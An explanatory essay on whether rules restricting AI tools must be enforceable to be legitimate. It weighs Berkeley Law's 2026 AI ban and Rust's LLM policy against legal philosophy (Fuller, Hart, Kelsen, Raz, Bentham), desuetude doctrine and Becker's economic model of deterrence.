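# Must a rule on AI tools be enforceable to be legitimate? The comparisons with drug prohibition, murder law and age verification

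## The argument about unenforceable AI rules and the comparisons it uses

Institutions such as legislatures, universities, academic journals and volunteer free-software projects have made rules restricting the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Most of the recent rules concern generative AI, which includes systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or computer code on request. US state lawmakers introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, nearly double the 2024 number, and enacted almost 150, according to Curl and Rozenshtein's *Mapping AI Policy* (2026).

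Opponents of a rule on AI tools often argue that nobody can enforce it, so it is pointless or the institution has no right to make it. They cite drug prohibition and the online age checks that teenagers get around. Defenders answer that no state fully enforces any law, not even the law against murder, and that a rule can discourage conduct or set a standard even if some people break it without being caught.

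### The Berkeley ban

On 21 May 2026, UC Berkeley's law school announced a near-total ban on AI in coursework. Students may not use AI to conceive, outline, draft, revise, translate or edit any work they submit for credit, and may not use it in exams, according to the ABA Journal's *UC Berkeley Law School restricts use of AI by students*. Asking a chatbot to correct grammar breaks the rule. Students may use AI to find sources for a paper or to tutor themselves before class. Any instructor can opt out of the ban, and Chris Hoofnagle, the Berkeley law professor who helped write the policy, said in an interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* (2026) that no dean reviews that decision.

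Berkeley changed its AI policy partly because of enforcement problems. The earlier policy allowed AI for brainstorming and grammar correction, and Hoofnagle said this had become a "get out of jail free" card because students accused of plagiarism replied that they had only corrected their grammar. A wider ban removes that defence but does little to help instructors notice AI use. In TaxProf Blog's *UC Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Mike Madison surveyed the first days of commentary and found near-general agreement, among supporters and critics alike, that enforcement would be difficult if not impossible. Hoofnagle also conceded that the policy has loopholes. Standard searches in the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw now return a machine-written summary, and the school "obviously can't ban search", he said in *UC Berkeley's 'Stricter' Policy Doesn't Ban AI, Professor Says*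 (2026).

One post lamenting the ban called it "unrealistic" and "unenforceable". Adam Kotsko, in *Every law is unenforceable*, replied that the same is true of all laws. Murders and robberies happen every day in every country, and drunk driving is close to inevitable in American towns built around the car. Short of total surveillance, the police can do little to stop a drunk person from getting behind the wheel, yet nobody proposes to legalise drunk driving. Kotsko thinks critics of technology rules expect them to be 100 percent effective, a standard they apply to no other rule. He bans AI in his own courses and is sure that he has missed papers written with it. He thinks the ban is still worthwhile because it forces students to hide their AI use, keeps them from discussing it as normal, and may make them ashamed. He offers no evidence that students do feel ashamed, but his further claim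 that every institution may make rules to express its values does not depend on whether they do.

### Ban or regulate

Taggart Tech's *GenAI* (2026), a blog essay of 4 June by a former debate coach, presents the wider dispute as a school debate between "ban" and "regulate". Taggart writes the speeches for both sides, deliberately cites nothing to support them, and asks readers not to treat either as the author's own position.

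Supporters of a ban on generative AI list its harms: models are trained on writing and personal data that their makers took without consent, data centres use water and energy, the output contains errors, and users' skills wither. Supporters of regulation reply that these harms are manageable and object to bans in general. They argue that criminalising narcotics neither stemmed the flow of drugs nor cured addicts, and that banning anything people want creates a black market and a population of punished users. A ban on generative AI, they say, would leave a wholly unregulated market and users who feel forced to lie. In a workplace or a software project, such lying does practical harm, because colleagues who know that a machine produced something can check it for the errors machines tend to make.

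When asked "So we shouldn't ban murder?", supporters of regulation answer that the comparison is false because a murderer directly harms another person and someone using a chatbot does nothing comparable. They also argue that a state ban would be ineffective without draconian enforcement and would require a new agency, which might as well set conditions for AI development, as the US Environmental Protection Agency does for pollution. A software project that wanted to exclude AI completely, they say, would have to monitor its contributors' computers.

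The murder reply is a counterexample to the general claim that a rule people keep breaking is not worth having. One good law that people keep breaking is enough to refute that claim. Anyone who answers that murder is far worse than chatbot use is defending a narrower claim, that imperfect enforcement is tolerable when the harm is grave but not when it is slight. That may well be right, but applying it to AI depends on how much harm AI use does, which the two sides disagreed about to begin with. The drug comparison is open to a similar objection, because one failed prohibition cannot establish that prohibitions fail in general. Taggart's regulating speaker does make that general claim, saying that nobody can name a ban that stopped a behaviour, which is plausible only if "stopped" means "eliminated".

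Both camps predict that people will hide their AI use, but they disagree about whether that is good. Kotsko wants AI users to hide, because hiding marks the conduct as shameful. The speaker for regulation counts hiding as a harm, because hidden errors are harder to catch. Which of them is right probably depends on the rule's purpose. A law school that wants students to learn to think can tolerate some concealment more easily than a project whose code other people will run.

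Taggart's conclusion is "reject personally, regulate or ban organizationally, regulate societally". Taggart shares most of the worries of those who want a ban, but thinks people will build and use language models whatever a state prohibits, dislikes the thought of anyone facing charges for it, and would rather see governments enforce laws on pollution, water and energy. Taggart does support bans within organisations, and helped introduce a firm one on AI in authored works at IFIN. So Taggart treats the difficulty of enforcement as a much stronger objection to a criminal law than to an organisation's internal rule.

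### The argument in steps

Without the comparisons, the objection comes to this:

1. People will break the rule widely, and the rule-maker will miss most of the violations.
2. A rule of that kind does no good, or does more harm than good.
3. So the institution should not make the rule.

The first step is a prediction, and for AI in education it has some support. Gallup found in 2026 that 57 percent of US college students use AI in coursework at least weekly, as the Dallas Express reported. That figure includes use that instructors allow, so it is better evidence of demand than of cheating. But some violations are visible in the submitted work. Under the Berkeley policy, citing a nonexistent source raises a presumption of banned AI use. Stanford Law School's *Use of Generative AI Technology* contains the same presumption, with penalties up to a failing grade. The prediction is therefore more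 likely to hold for a student who brainstorms with AI at home than for one who cites an invented case.

"Does no good" and "does more harm than good" are separate claims that need separate evidence. To show that a rule does no good, an opponent has to rule out at least two effects. The first is *deterrence*, the reduction in violations that comes from fear of a penalty. It depends on the *detection probability*, the chance that someone notices a violation and traces it to the person responsible, and on the *expected penalty*, the probability of punishment multiplied by its size. A 2 percent chance of a $1,000 fine is an expected penalty of $20. Punishment can be rarer than detection, because an instructor may be sure that a student used AI but unable to prove it. The second is an *expressive effect*, a change in behaviour that comes from what a rule conveys about right and wrong or about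 what other people do, apart from any penalty. Kotsko hopes for an effect of this kind, through shame.

Some rule-makers accept the first step and reject the second. The maintainers of the programming language Rust acknowledge in the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* that many of its clauses are unenforceable. (LLM stands for large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots.) They say they want to remove plausible deniability, so that a contributor must either follow the policy or break it knowingly. The policy's original author, Nelson (2026), adds in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that a plain duty to disclose lets moderators identify a violation from what someone did and consider the person's intentions later, when deciding how to respond.

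Two terms describe the harm that an unenforceable rule is said to do. *Unequal compliance* means that a rule restrains only those who obey it voluntarily. In *Inside Berkeley Law's New AI Policy*, the legal software company Clio compares Berkeley's ban with New York's much-ignored rule against jaywalking and argues that students who follow the ban may end up behind the "secret cyborgs" who do not. *Selective enforcement* means applying a rule to some violators and not to others who did the same thing. In American constitutional law, a plaintiff who alleges it must ordinarily first show that they were treated differently from others "similarly situated", as a National Academies text on the liability of transport authorities explains. Daniel Linna of Northwestern University's law school predicts something close to this for Berkeley. Detection software is unreliable and professors have hunches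 about what machine prose looks like, so the ban, Linna told the Daily Journal for *Berkeley law school adopts sweeping restrictions on student AI use* (2026), is "going to be unfairly enforced". Penalizing a student who never used AI would be an error rather than selective enforcement, and a worse fault.

Even a rule that does some good may be worse than an alternative. William Hubbard, deputy dean of the University of Chicago Law School, told the same paper that a school can design its classrooms so that AI use is impossible, and some Chicago professors already forbid laptops during discussion. The enforcement argument is strong here because it favours one way of reaching a goal over another. It supports replacing a ban with a duty to disclose less well, because a student who can secretly break a ban can also secretly break a disclosure rule, although with less reason to.

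Many of Berkeley's critics make objections that don't depend on whether its policy can be enforced, and if they are right, perfect enforcement would make the policy worse. Seth Chandler of the University of Houston argues that the policy fails on substance because it replaces supervised practice with prohibition. In JURIST's *Law School AI Bans Teach Exactly the Wrong Lesson*, Donald Tobin and Samuel Irwin argue that graduates won't have to judge machine-written analysis until a client's livelihood is at stake, and that the grammar clause is cruel to dyslexic students.

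### Worthless, unjust, or not really law

Opponents who argue that a rule will go largely unenforced draw at least three different conclusions from this. One is that the rule is worthless, meaning that it changes nothing, or nothing worth the trouble. Another is that it is unjust in how it treats people, for instance the few it punishes or the honest people it puts at a disadvantage. A third is that it is not really law, meaning that it does not exist as a rule of the system in question. Any one of these can be true of a rule without the others. For example, an effective ban can still be unjust.

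The last verdict concerns *validity*, or whether a rule counts as law in its legal system, whatever its merits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Positivism* explains that, according to legal positivism, a policy's inefficiency is never enough reason to doubt that it is law, and people can have legal obligations even when there is no probability of a sanction. A law school's AI policy is not law in this sense, but similarly, if the faculty adopted it by the proper procedure, it is the school's rule however many students ignore it.

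"Illegitimate" is a further charge, and people often use it loosely for all three. Legitimacy is the right of a rule-maker to impose a rule and expect obedience. The sociologist Max Weber used the word differently, to mean people's belief that the rule-maker has that right. Legitimacy also differs from justice. The philosopher John Rawls held that an institution could be legitimate and still unjust, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010). Whether a right to rule can depend on the ability to enforce is a question for theories of legitimate law, and observing that students will cheat does not settle it.

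### Five meanings of "unenforceable"

The word itself covers several complaints, and each has a different remedy.

| What "unenforceable" can mean | An AI example | What a rule-maker could do |
|---|---|---|
| The rule is less than fully effective | A law requires labels on AI images, and some images lose the label in a screenshot | Accept it, as with every other rule |
| Nobody can detect violations | A student asks a chatbot at home for an essay topic | Move the task into a supervised room |
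| The rule-maker cannot identify or reach violators | A foreign developer releases a model that domestic law forbids | Bind a company within its jurisdiction |
| Enforcement costs too much | Volunteers would have to investigate the origin of every code submission | Put the burden of disclosure on the author |
| Enforcement would need intolerable surveillance | A project would have to monitor its contributors' computers | Regulate only what contributors submit |

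Kotsko's reply refutes the first complaint but not the other four. Someone who says that Berkeley cannot detect brainstorming with AI is not asking for 100 percent effectiveness, so pointing out that some murders go undetected does not answer them. The complaint about the work of enforcement can also be serious. Nelson counted 1,281 open code submissions in Rust's main repository, which already had too few reviewers before language models arrived. Remedies exist, but they have drawbacks. Princeton decided in 2026 to supervise all in-person exams, the largest change to its honour code in 133 years, and the Daily Princetonian listed AI among the reasons.

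Writers easily confuse these meanings. In *YOU CANNOT BAN MATH, SOFTWARE, OR PHYSICS*, the blogger guillermopower quotes a 2013 US government memo on 3D-printed guns, according to which a ban "may deter, but cannot completely prevent" their production, and treats this as an official admission that the ban cannot work. The memo did warn that the design files would be hard to control online. But a ban that deters production works to some extent, and no law prevents every violation.

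It is more useful to call a rule *enforceable* if the rule-maker can apply it to a substantial share of violations, rather than all of them, at a cost and level of intrusion it can accept. Enforceability is a matter of degree, and one policy can contain some clauses that are easy to enforce and others that are very hard to enforce. Berkeley can enforce its ban on using AI in a supervised exam far more easily than its ban on using AI to brainstorm.

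### Who makes the rule, and whom it binds

Enforceability also depends on who makes the rule and who is subject to it. A state can fine or imprison people, and its rules apply even to those who never agreed to them. A university can lower a student's grade or expel them. A software project can do little more than reject a contribution or ban its author, but it needs little else because nobody has a right to have their code accepted. Rust's policy covers a single repository and doesn't restrict private use of AI, so enforcing most of it doesn't require knowing what people do on their own machines. Zig, another programming language, forbids AI-generated material even in personal use, by Taggart's account, so its rule is much harder to enforce.

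A rule may bind a user, like the Berkeley student, or a developer. Amnesty International's *Unlawful by design* calls for a ban on generative AI systems built by unlawfully collecting data from the web, which would bind the companies that make them. A rule may also bind an *intermediary*, a company between the rule-maker and the user, such as a platform, app store or AI provider. The rule-maker can compel the intermediary to apply the rule. *Age verification* usually works this way. The website has to check a user's age by document, payment card, face estimate or similar evidence instead of taking the user's word.

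Intermediaries matter because of how people obtain AI. A *hosted model* runs on its provider's computers, so the provider can refuse a request or cut off a user. With an *open-weight model*, anyone can download the parameters, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour, and run the model without the developer's further involvement. People can get round a restriction on a hosted model in two ways. *Circumvention* is evading the restriction to get the same thing from the same source, for example with a *VPN* (virtual private network), which hides a user's location from the websites they visit. *Substitution* is switching to another source or product that the rule does not reach in practice, such as an open-weight model from abroad.

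An American order of June 2026 shows the difference between enforcing a rule and achieving its purpose. On 12 June, as guillermopower recounts, the US government told the AI company Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not reliably identify foreign users in real time, so it shut both models off worldwide. On 28 June the Chinese company Zhipu AI, which was beyond the order's reach, reported that its latest model came close to Mythos at finding security bugs, and guillermopower concludes that the ban had only disarmed law-abiding defenders. Yet the order was entirely enforceable against Anthropic, which obeyed it at once. The threat to its purpose was that users could switch to other models, and stricter enforcement against Anthropic would not have prevented that.

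## Whether legitimate law has to be enforceable

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, made the most serious case that law depends on how officials apply it. His *Positivism and Fidelity to Law* (1958) describes an absolute monarch who threatens to punish disobedience but is too forgetful to find out who obeyed, and so regularly punishes loyal subjects and rewards disobedient ones. Even a wholly selfish ruler gains nothing from such commands, because obeying them makes subjects no safer.

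### Impossible rules and ignored rules

Fuller's *The Morality of Law* (1964, revised edition 1969) lists eight ways to fail to make law. A ruler can decide every case without rules, keep the rules secret, make them retroactive, write them so that nobody understands them, let them contradict each other, demand the impossible, change them constantly, or announce one rule and apply another. Fuller thought that complete failure in any of these ways leaves people with no legal system. Partial failure is common and makes a legal system worse without abolishing it.

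Opponents of unenforceable rules can appeal to two items on the list: the requirement that people be able to obey, and the requirement that official action match the declared rule. Most AI rules that are hard to enforce easily meet the first requirement. A student working at home can refrain from asking a chatbot for an essay topic even if the instructor cannot see the screen. But some rules would be impossible to obey, such as one forbidding law students to see any machine-written search summary, or a law requiring developers to guarantee that a chatbot never makes a false statement. Fuller saw that such rules corrupt their administration, because officials must either punish people for what they could not help or overlook the violations.

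The match between official action and declared rule is at greater risk, but a low chance of detection does not by itself destroy it. Police who solve few burglaries still apply burglary law if they arrest the burglars they identify. Officials depart from the declared rule when they ignore violations they know about, or punish a few violators on a whim. Fuller's example was the American laws against selling contraceptives, which some legislatures kept as a symbol while knowing that nobody would or could enforce them. Fuller thought this seriously damaged the morality of law and that the damage would spread to the rest of the legal system. He also complained of a familiar political trick, in which legislators please one group by passing a statute and its opponents by leaving it largely unenforced.

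Fuller's criticism applies to a professor who announces an AI ban, notices obvious violations and ignores them. It doesn't apply to one who acts on every violation that can be proved, even if few can be. It also doesn't apply to a Berkeley instructor who openly opts out, because the policy allows that.

### An effective system and its ineffective rules

Hans Kelsen, the Austrian jurist who wrote *Pure Theory of Law*, held that a legal norm is valid only if it belongs to a system that is by and large effective. After a successful revolution, the old constitution stops being law because officials and the population now follow a different one. A system can be effective because people obey its rules or because officials apply sanctions when they don't, so voluntary compliance contributes to its effectiveness. Occasional violations don't undermine a norm's validity. Kelsen even thought that a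 norm nobody could violate would be pointless, because it would command what will happen anyway.

Kelsen held that a norm eventually ceases to be valid if nobody ever obeys or applies it. This requirement is minimal, and a ban on AI tools that some students follow and some instructors apply meets it.

H. L. A. Hart, the British philosopher to whom Fuller was replying in 1958, distinguished more sharply between a legal system and its individual rules. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart gave two minimum conditions for a legal system to exist. The population must generally obey its rules, and officials must accept a shared "rule of recognition", the standard they use to identify law, such as enactment by parliament. A particular rule is valid if it meets that standard. In Hart's view, a rule can be valid even if people disobey it more often than not, unless the rule of recognition excludes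 rules that have long been ineffective.

A rule gets its legal status from its source. Officials have to accept the legislature as a lawmaker in practice, or the rule would have no legal system to belong to. But a parking regulation that takes effect this morning is law before anyone has parked illegally or received a ticket. A law school's AI policy likewise gets its status from a faculty whose decisions on grades and degrees are carried out. A self-appointed regulator whom everybody ignores on every subject can't give its rules that status.

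The legal philosopher Joseph Raz connected power to legitimacy as well as to validity. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by deciding for themselves. Much of the case for political authority rests on its ability to coordinate people and to get them out of situations in which everyone acts in self-interest and ends up worse off. An authority without effective power can do neither. For example, drivers gain nothing by following the traffic code of a government in exile, however good the code is, if everyone else drives on the other side.

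Raz's condition applies to the authority as a whole, so a government or a university does not lose its legitimacy because one of its rules is ineffective. However, Raz also held that an authority can be legitimate on some matters and not on others. Opponents can therefore argue more narrowly that an otherwise legitimate institution has no authority over a matter on which its directives achieve nothing.

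How far that argument applies depends on why people should follow the rule. If a professor grades on a curve and bans AI to keep the competition fair, a student who complies when nearly everyone else cheats only loses marks, so much of the reason to comply is gone. But if the ban is meant to help students learn to write, each student still has a reason to comply, however many classmates cheat. The same is true in a software project that wants fewer unchecked errors, since every contributor who complies saves the reviewers some work.

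### When to leave conduct unpunished

Fuller, Kelsen, Hart and Raz asked what law and authority are. Earlier writers asked the more practical question of which bad acts a lawmaker should leave alone.

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas argued in the article *Whether it belongs to the human law to repress all vices?* that it does not. He reasoned that most people subject to the law are not perfect in virtue, so it should forbid only the graver vices, from which the majority can abstain, and chiefly those that hurt others. His examples were murder and theft, which society must prohibit to survive. If lawmakers demand more than imperfect people can bear, he wrote, "the precepts are despised", and people go on to worse evils out of contempt.

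This is why the persistence of murder is no argument against murder law. Most people can refrain from killing, and the harm is grave. For AI rules, the test is whether most people *could* comply, and figures on how many students use chatbots do not settle that. Aquinas was writing here about what to forbid, and he treated the duty to obey separately. According to Aquinas's *The Summa Theologica* (1947 edition), human laws bind in conscience if they are just, which depends on whether they serve the common good, stay within the lawmaker's power and distribute burdens fairly. The likelihood of catching violators is not one of these conditions, although unequal compliance could make the burdens unfair.

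Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, started from the premise that all punishment is an evil and needs a greater benefit to justify it. In *Cases Unmeet for Punishment*, a chapter of *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he distinguished four kinds of case in which lawmakers should not punish:

- Punishment is groundless if the act does no harm on the whole, for example because the person affected freely consented.
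- It is inefficacious if it cannot prevent the harm.
- It is unprofitable if it does more harm than it prevents.
- It is needless if something cheaper, such as instruction, would work as well.

Bentham used "inefficacious" for threats that cannot influence the person at all, not for threats against hard-to-detect offences. His examples are retroactive laws, unpublished laws, infants, the insane, and people acting under a threat worse than the penalty. He discussed poor detection in a later chapter, *Of the Limits of the Penal Branch of Jurisprudence*, as a reason punishment can be unprofitable. When detection is unlikely, lawmakers have to raise the penalty to compensate. If an offence is worth $100 to the offender and officials catch one offender in fifty, the fine has to exceed $5,000. Bentham thought such calculations were guesswork. If temptation is strong and detection seems too unlikely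 to worry about, people will keep offending, and the occasional punishment adds suffering without deterring anyone.

Bentham counted among the harms of a law the suffering of people who are punished, the fear of those who might be, the distress of their families, and the restraint on people who obey. The restraint exists even if officials never punish anyone. Under a ban on AI grammar correction, it falls on the dyslexic student who follows the rule. Bentham also warned that a vaguely defined offence endangers the innocent, and thought this was why most legislators had not outlawed rudeness and ingratitude. A ban on "using AI" carries a similar danger now that search engines and word processors include it.

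Bentham's clearest example is drunkenness. A legislator who tried to eliminate it by punishment would fail, and collecting the evidence would mean "spreading dismay through every family". He recommended at most a mild censure in notorious cases, to give the conduct "a slight shade of artificial disrepute". Kotsko hopes a classroom ban will have a similar effect. But Bentham was discussing conduct that he thought mainly harmed the person doing it. He saw few cases, if any, in which it would be inexpedient to punish someone for injuring a neighbour. So his argument is stronger against punishing students who skip the work of learning than against punishing lawyers who file invented citations.

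Herbert Packer, a Stanford law professor, turned concerns like these into criteria for criminal law. In *The Limits of the Criminal Sanction* (1968), Packer argued that the case for making conduct a crime is best when six conditions hold:

1. Most people see the conduct as a serious social threat, and no significant part of society condones it.
2. Punishing it would serve the purposes of punishment.
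3. Suppressing it would not discourage desirable conduct.
4. Officials can enforce the law even-handedly.
5. Enforcement would not put the criminal process under severe strain.
6. There is no reasonable alternative to criminal punishment.

Two of Packer's six criteria, even-handed enforcement and strain on the criminal process, concern enforceability directly, and both are hard to satisfy when much of the public condones the conduct. A criminal ban on private chatbot use would probably fail most of the six. The criteria apply much less to a professor lowering a grade or a maintainer rejecting a code submission, because neither action involves police, a trial or prison. Taggart's preference for bans within organisations over criminal bans fits this difference.

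### Laws that nobody can enforce by design

Legal systems also contain rules that their makers deliberately left without a sanction. Roman jurists classified statutes by what happened when people broke them. A *lex perfecta* made the forbidden transaction void. A *lex minus quam perfecta* punished the offender but let the transaction stand. A *lex imperfecta*, or imperfect law, did neither. The standard example is the *lex Cincia* of 204 BC, which limited the size of gifts to people outside a circle of relatives but did not void a larger gift or penalise anyone for making it. The statute still had legal consequences, because Roman magistrates let donors who had promised too large a gift but not yet handed it over plead the statute as a defence when the recipient sued.

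John Austin, a nineteenth-century English jurist, defined laws as commands backed by threats. He accepted that, under this definition, an imperfect law in the Roman sense, meaning one with no penalty for breaking it, is closer to advice than to law. But unlike advice, such a law could give someone a defence in court.

Modern courts also recognise duties that they cannot compel anyone to perform. In English law, a creditor who waits too long to sue over an ordinary debt can no longer enforce it in court, but the debt still exists, so a debtor who then pays it cannot demand the money back. In *Kentucky v. Dennison* (1861), the US Supreme Court recognised that the governor of Ohio had a duty to hand over a man whom Kentucky had charged with helping an enslaved woman escape, but held that no federal court could make the governor do it. The Court did not overrule that decision until 1987. Under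 Article 37 of India's constitution, the state has a duty to apply the constitution's principles of social policy when it makes laws, but no court can enforce them.

These examples refute the claim that each rule needs its own sanction. They also show that a rule without a penalty can matter in a later dispute, much as the Rust maintainers expect their unenforceable clauses to deprive a contributor of an excuse. They do not prove that a legal system could do without coercion, because they all come from systems that enforce most of their rules. Hart and Kelsen would expect such a system to be able to work with some rules unenforced.

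### Desuetude

A few legal systems do void a statute after long disuse, under a doctrine called *desuetude*. The leading American case is *Committee on Legal Ethics v. Printz* (1992), from the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia. A manager had embezzled $395,515 from an oil company. Charles Printz Jr., a lawyer and the son of the company's owner, negotiated for repayment and sent the manager a final letter offering a choice between a strict repayment plan and prosecution. A 1923 statute made it a crime to take money for not prosecuting, and the state bar's ethics committee wanted Printz publicly reprimanded under a separate professional rule.

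The court agreed that Printz appeared to have broken the statute, but dismissed the charges. It held that a criminal statute may become void through desuetude if three things are true:

1. The statute forbids only acts that are wrong because the law prohibits them (*malum prohibitum*), as opposed to acts that are wrong in themselves (*malum in se*).
2. People have violated it openly and pervasively for a long period.
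3. The authorities have had a conspicuous policy of not enforcing it.

The court found no reported prosecution under the statute since 1938. It voided the statute only to the extent that it stopped victims from seeking their own money back, so demanding extra money for silence remained a crime.

The court based the doctrine on fair notice. Someone prosecuted under a law the state has ignored for decades had no reason to expect prosecution and is being singled out. This reasoning does not apply to murder. The court remarked that even if nobody had been prosecuted for an axe murder since Lizzie Borden's acquittal in 1893, the state could still prosecute one today, because everyone understands that axe murder is wrong. The legislature can also revive a statute that has lapsed through disuse by passing it again, so in the court's view disuse does not take away the right to make the rule.

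The worry that an unenforced law could suddenly be revived is realistic. As the Supreme Court of Appeals of West Virginia recounted, Connecticut banned the use of contraceptives in 1879 and apparently prosecuted only once, in a 1940 test case, while drug stores sold them openly. In *Poe v. Ullman* (1961), the US Supreme Court declined to rule on whether the ban was constitutional, partly because the state plainly did not enforce it. Months later, Connecticut prosecuted two people who had opened a birth-control clinic in New Haven. Their appeal became *Griswold v. Connecticut* (1965), in which the Court struck down the law on privacy grounds.

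Most American courts nevertheless reject desuetude, and English law does not let statutes lapse through disuse. In *District of Columbia v. John R. Thompson Co.* (1953), the US Supreme Court held that failure to enforce a law does not modify or repeal it. The case concerned laws from the 1870s that forbade restaurants in Washington to refuse customers because of their race. Officials had ignored these laws for generations. If disuse could repeal a law, officials could have abolished a civil-rights protection by not enforcing it. Under the West Virginia test, the laws would have survived only if a judge counted racial discrimination as wrong in itself.

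Even the West Virginia test would give opponents of a new AI rule little help. The rule has no long history of disuse, and an institution that tries to catch violators but usually fails does not have a policy of nonenforcement.

### Enforceability as a drafting test

Lawmakers can also consider enforceability before they adopt a rule. According to Parker and Nielsen's *Compliance*, Dick Ruimschotel developed the "Table of Eleven" with the Dutch Ministry of Justice to help the government judge whether officials could enforce new legislation in a way that led people to comply. Its designers recommend applying it to one group of people and a few specific obligations at a time. The version below follows Elffers, van der Heijden and Hezemans (2003), in *Explaining Regulatory Non-compliance*.

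| Factor | What the drafter considers |
|---|---|
| Knowledge and clarity | Whether people know and understand the rule |
| Costs and benefits | What people gain or lose by obeying or breaking it |
| Acceptability | Whether they find this rule reasonable |
| Norm conformity | Whether they generally respect laws and authorities |
| Informal control | How friends, neighbours and others under the rule would react |
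| Spontaneous detection | The chance that a violation comes to light without an official check |
| Control density | The chance that officials check a given case |
| Control depth | The chance that a check on a violator uncovers the violation |
| Targeting | How well officials direct checks at likely violators |
| Sanction certainty | The chance that a detected violation leads to a sanction |
| Sanction severity | How much the sanction hurts, including damage to reputation |

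Only the last five factors describe what the enforcing agency does. A drafter can therefore expect good compliance with a rule that officials seldom check, as long as people understand it, accept it and gain little by breaking it.

The table also helps locate a weakness in enforcement. With random checks, the probability of punishment is roughly control density multiplied by control depth multiplied by sanction certainty. Dutch inspectors visited about 10 percent of farms a year to enforce the law on agricultural chemicals. If a visit uncovered half the violations and half of those led to a sanction (invented figures), a violator would face a 2.5 percent chance of punishment each year. Law school instructors read every paper, so their control density is close to 100 percent. But reading a paper often cannot establish that a machine helped write it, so more checking of the same kind would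 not help much.

Elffers and colleagues tested the scheme on the farm-chemicals law and on a law that gave rent subsidies to about a million Dutch households. To encourage honest answers, they used randomized response, a survey method in which a chance device partly determines each answer, so that no single answer reveals what the person did. The benefits of breaking the law, social norms and deterrence helped explain compliance, while knowledge of the rules and general respect for law did not. The size of the effects differed considerably between the two laws, so a drafter cannot assume that a factor will matter as much for one rule as for another.

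In the Netherlands, an enforcement problem counts as a defect to fix before a bill passes. The Council of State advises on a bill's legal quality, policy analysis and implementation, but its advice does not bind parliament.

Enforceability has a similarly limited place in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a method for comparing national AI policies. It is one of 25 criteria and has four parts, each scored from 1 to 5: technical feasibility, monitoring of compliance, enforcement mechanisms and legal force. Under the default weights, enforceability contributes one thirtieth of the total, so a country that moved from the lowest to the highest score on all four parts would gain only 0.13 points on the five-point overall scale. Institutional capacity, a separate criterion, also covers some of what enforcement needs. The default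 weights are meant as a neutral starting point and don't show how important each criterion is. The scores are based on what official documents provide for, not on whether anyone enforces them.

Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, resembles the *lex imperfecta*. The government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose noncompliance, but the act contains no fines or criminal penalties for companies. Prabhakar and colleagues cite it to show that a rule can be a statute without being backed by coercion. Their own scale blurs this distinction, because a statute gets the top mark for legal force only if it has "strong, clearly defined enforcement powers and penalties".

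### Validity, legitimacy, or one reason among several

If every rule had to be enforceable to be valid, the law would change with detection technology. A ban on AI-written coursework would lapse when students worked at home and apply again in the exam hall. The release of a reliable AI detector would make lapsed rules valid again around the world. Kelsen's minimum and the West Virginia doctrine avoid this absurd result because they invalidate only rules that have long been out of use.

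Making enforceability a condition of legitimacy creates a different problem. A university that could not police its AI ban would have no right to impose it, but could remove that obstacle by installing monitoring software on every student's laptop. Few opponents of AI bans would consider that an improvement. They object to the monitoring, and a university that bans AI without monitoring laptops avoids that objection. Two narrower objections to legitimacy do hold up. One, drawn from Raz, is that a rule whose only purpose is coordination loses its claim to obedience if hardly anyone else complies. The other, drawn from Fuller, is that officials act wrongly if they keep a rule for show and knowingly ignore violations. Both depend on facts about the particular rule, and neither follows from the fact that many violators will escape.

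Enforceability is easy to defend as one factor among several in whether a law is legitimate, and it can be decisive. Difficulty of enforcement counts most against criminal punishment for private conduct that does little harm to others, where collecting evidence would require searching homes or devices. It counts much less against a rule with a mild penalty, a serious purpose and no better alternative. How much it counts also depends on how many people will follow the rule when they are unlikely to be caught breaking it.

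## How a weakly enforced rule can change behaviour

A rule can reduce violations even if officials seldom punish anyone. People may fear a small chance of a heavy penalty, find it a nuisance to hide what they are doing, feel ashamed, or copy others who comply. In an economic model of crime, some of these motives add together.

### One person's decision

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model in *Crime and Punishment* (1968, reprinted 1974). He assumed that people commit an offence when they expect more from it than from any other use of their time and resources. The number of offences therefore depends on the probability of conviction, the size of the punishment, and a variable for other influences, including lawful income and a person's "willingness to commit an illegal act". Because police, courts and prisons cost money, Becker asked how many offences a society should permit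 and how many offenders should go unpunished, rather than treating complete enforcement as the aim.

In the simplest version, a person breaks a rule if

*B* > *p* × *F*

where *B* is the benefit of breaking it, *p* is the probability of punishment and *F* is the penalty. Two more costs make the model more realistic. *E* is the cost of evasion, such as the time a student spends rewriting a chatbot's essay so that it sounds human. *N* is the norm cost, meaning guilt, shame or lost standing. The person now breaks the rule only if

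*B* > *p* × *F* + *E* + *N*

Suppose that people's benefits from breaking a rule are spread evenly from 0 to 100, that officials punish 1 percent of violations, and that the penalty is 1,000. The expected penalty is 10, which deters the 10 percent of people who would gain less than that. If evasion reduces the benefit by 15, the rule deters 25 percent. If violating a norm reduces it by another 20, the rule deters 45 percent. The rule can therefore deter almost half the population even though officials rarely enforce it, and the expected penalty accounts for less than a quarter of the effect.

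These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how the benefits are spread. If everyone stood to gain between 50 and 100, the same rule would deter nobody. The rule also works best on people who have the least to gain from breaking it. A ban on AI essays might stop a student who would have saved twenty minutes, but not one who would otherwise miss the deadline.

The evasion cost depends on enforcement, even though it is not a punishment. If officials would catch 10 percent of open violators but only 1 percent of careful ones, being careful reduces the expected penalty from 100 to 10, which is well worth a cost of 15. If officials stopped checking, nobody would hide violations, and the rule would no longer impose either the evasion cost of 15 or the expected penalty of 10.

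People differ in how much breaking a norm bothers them, so they comply unequally. For example, two students might each gain 40 by using a chatbot. One would feel guilty and lose 45 in total, so she complies, while the other would feel no guilt and lose only 25, so he doesn't.

### Certainty and severity

In this model, a 1 percent chance of losing 1,000 deters as well as a 10 percent chance of losing 100. Becker pointed out that if offenders behaved this way, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and punish those very harshly. Bentham's advice to raise the penalty when detection is unlikely follows the same reasoning.

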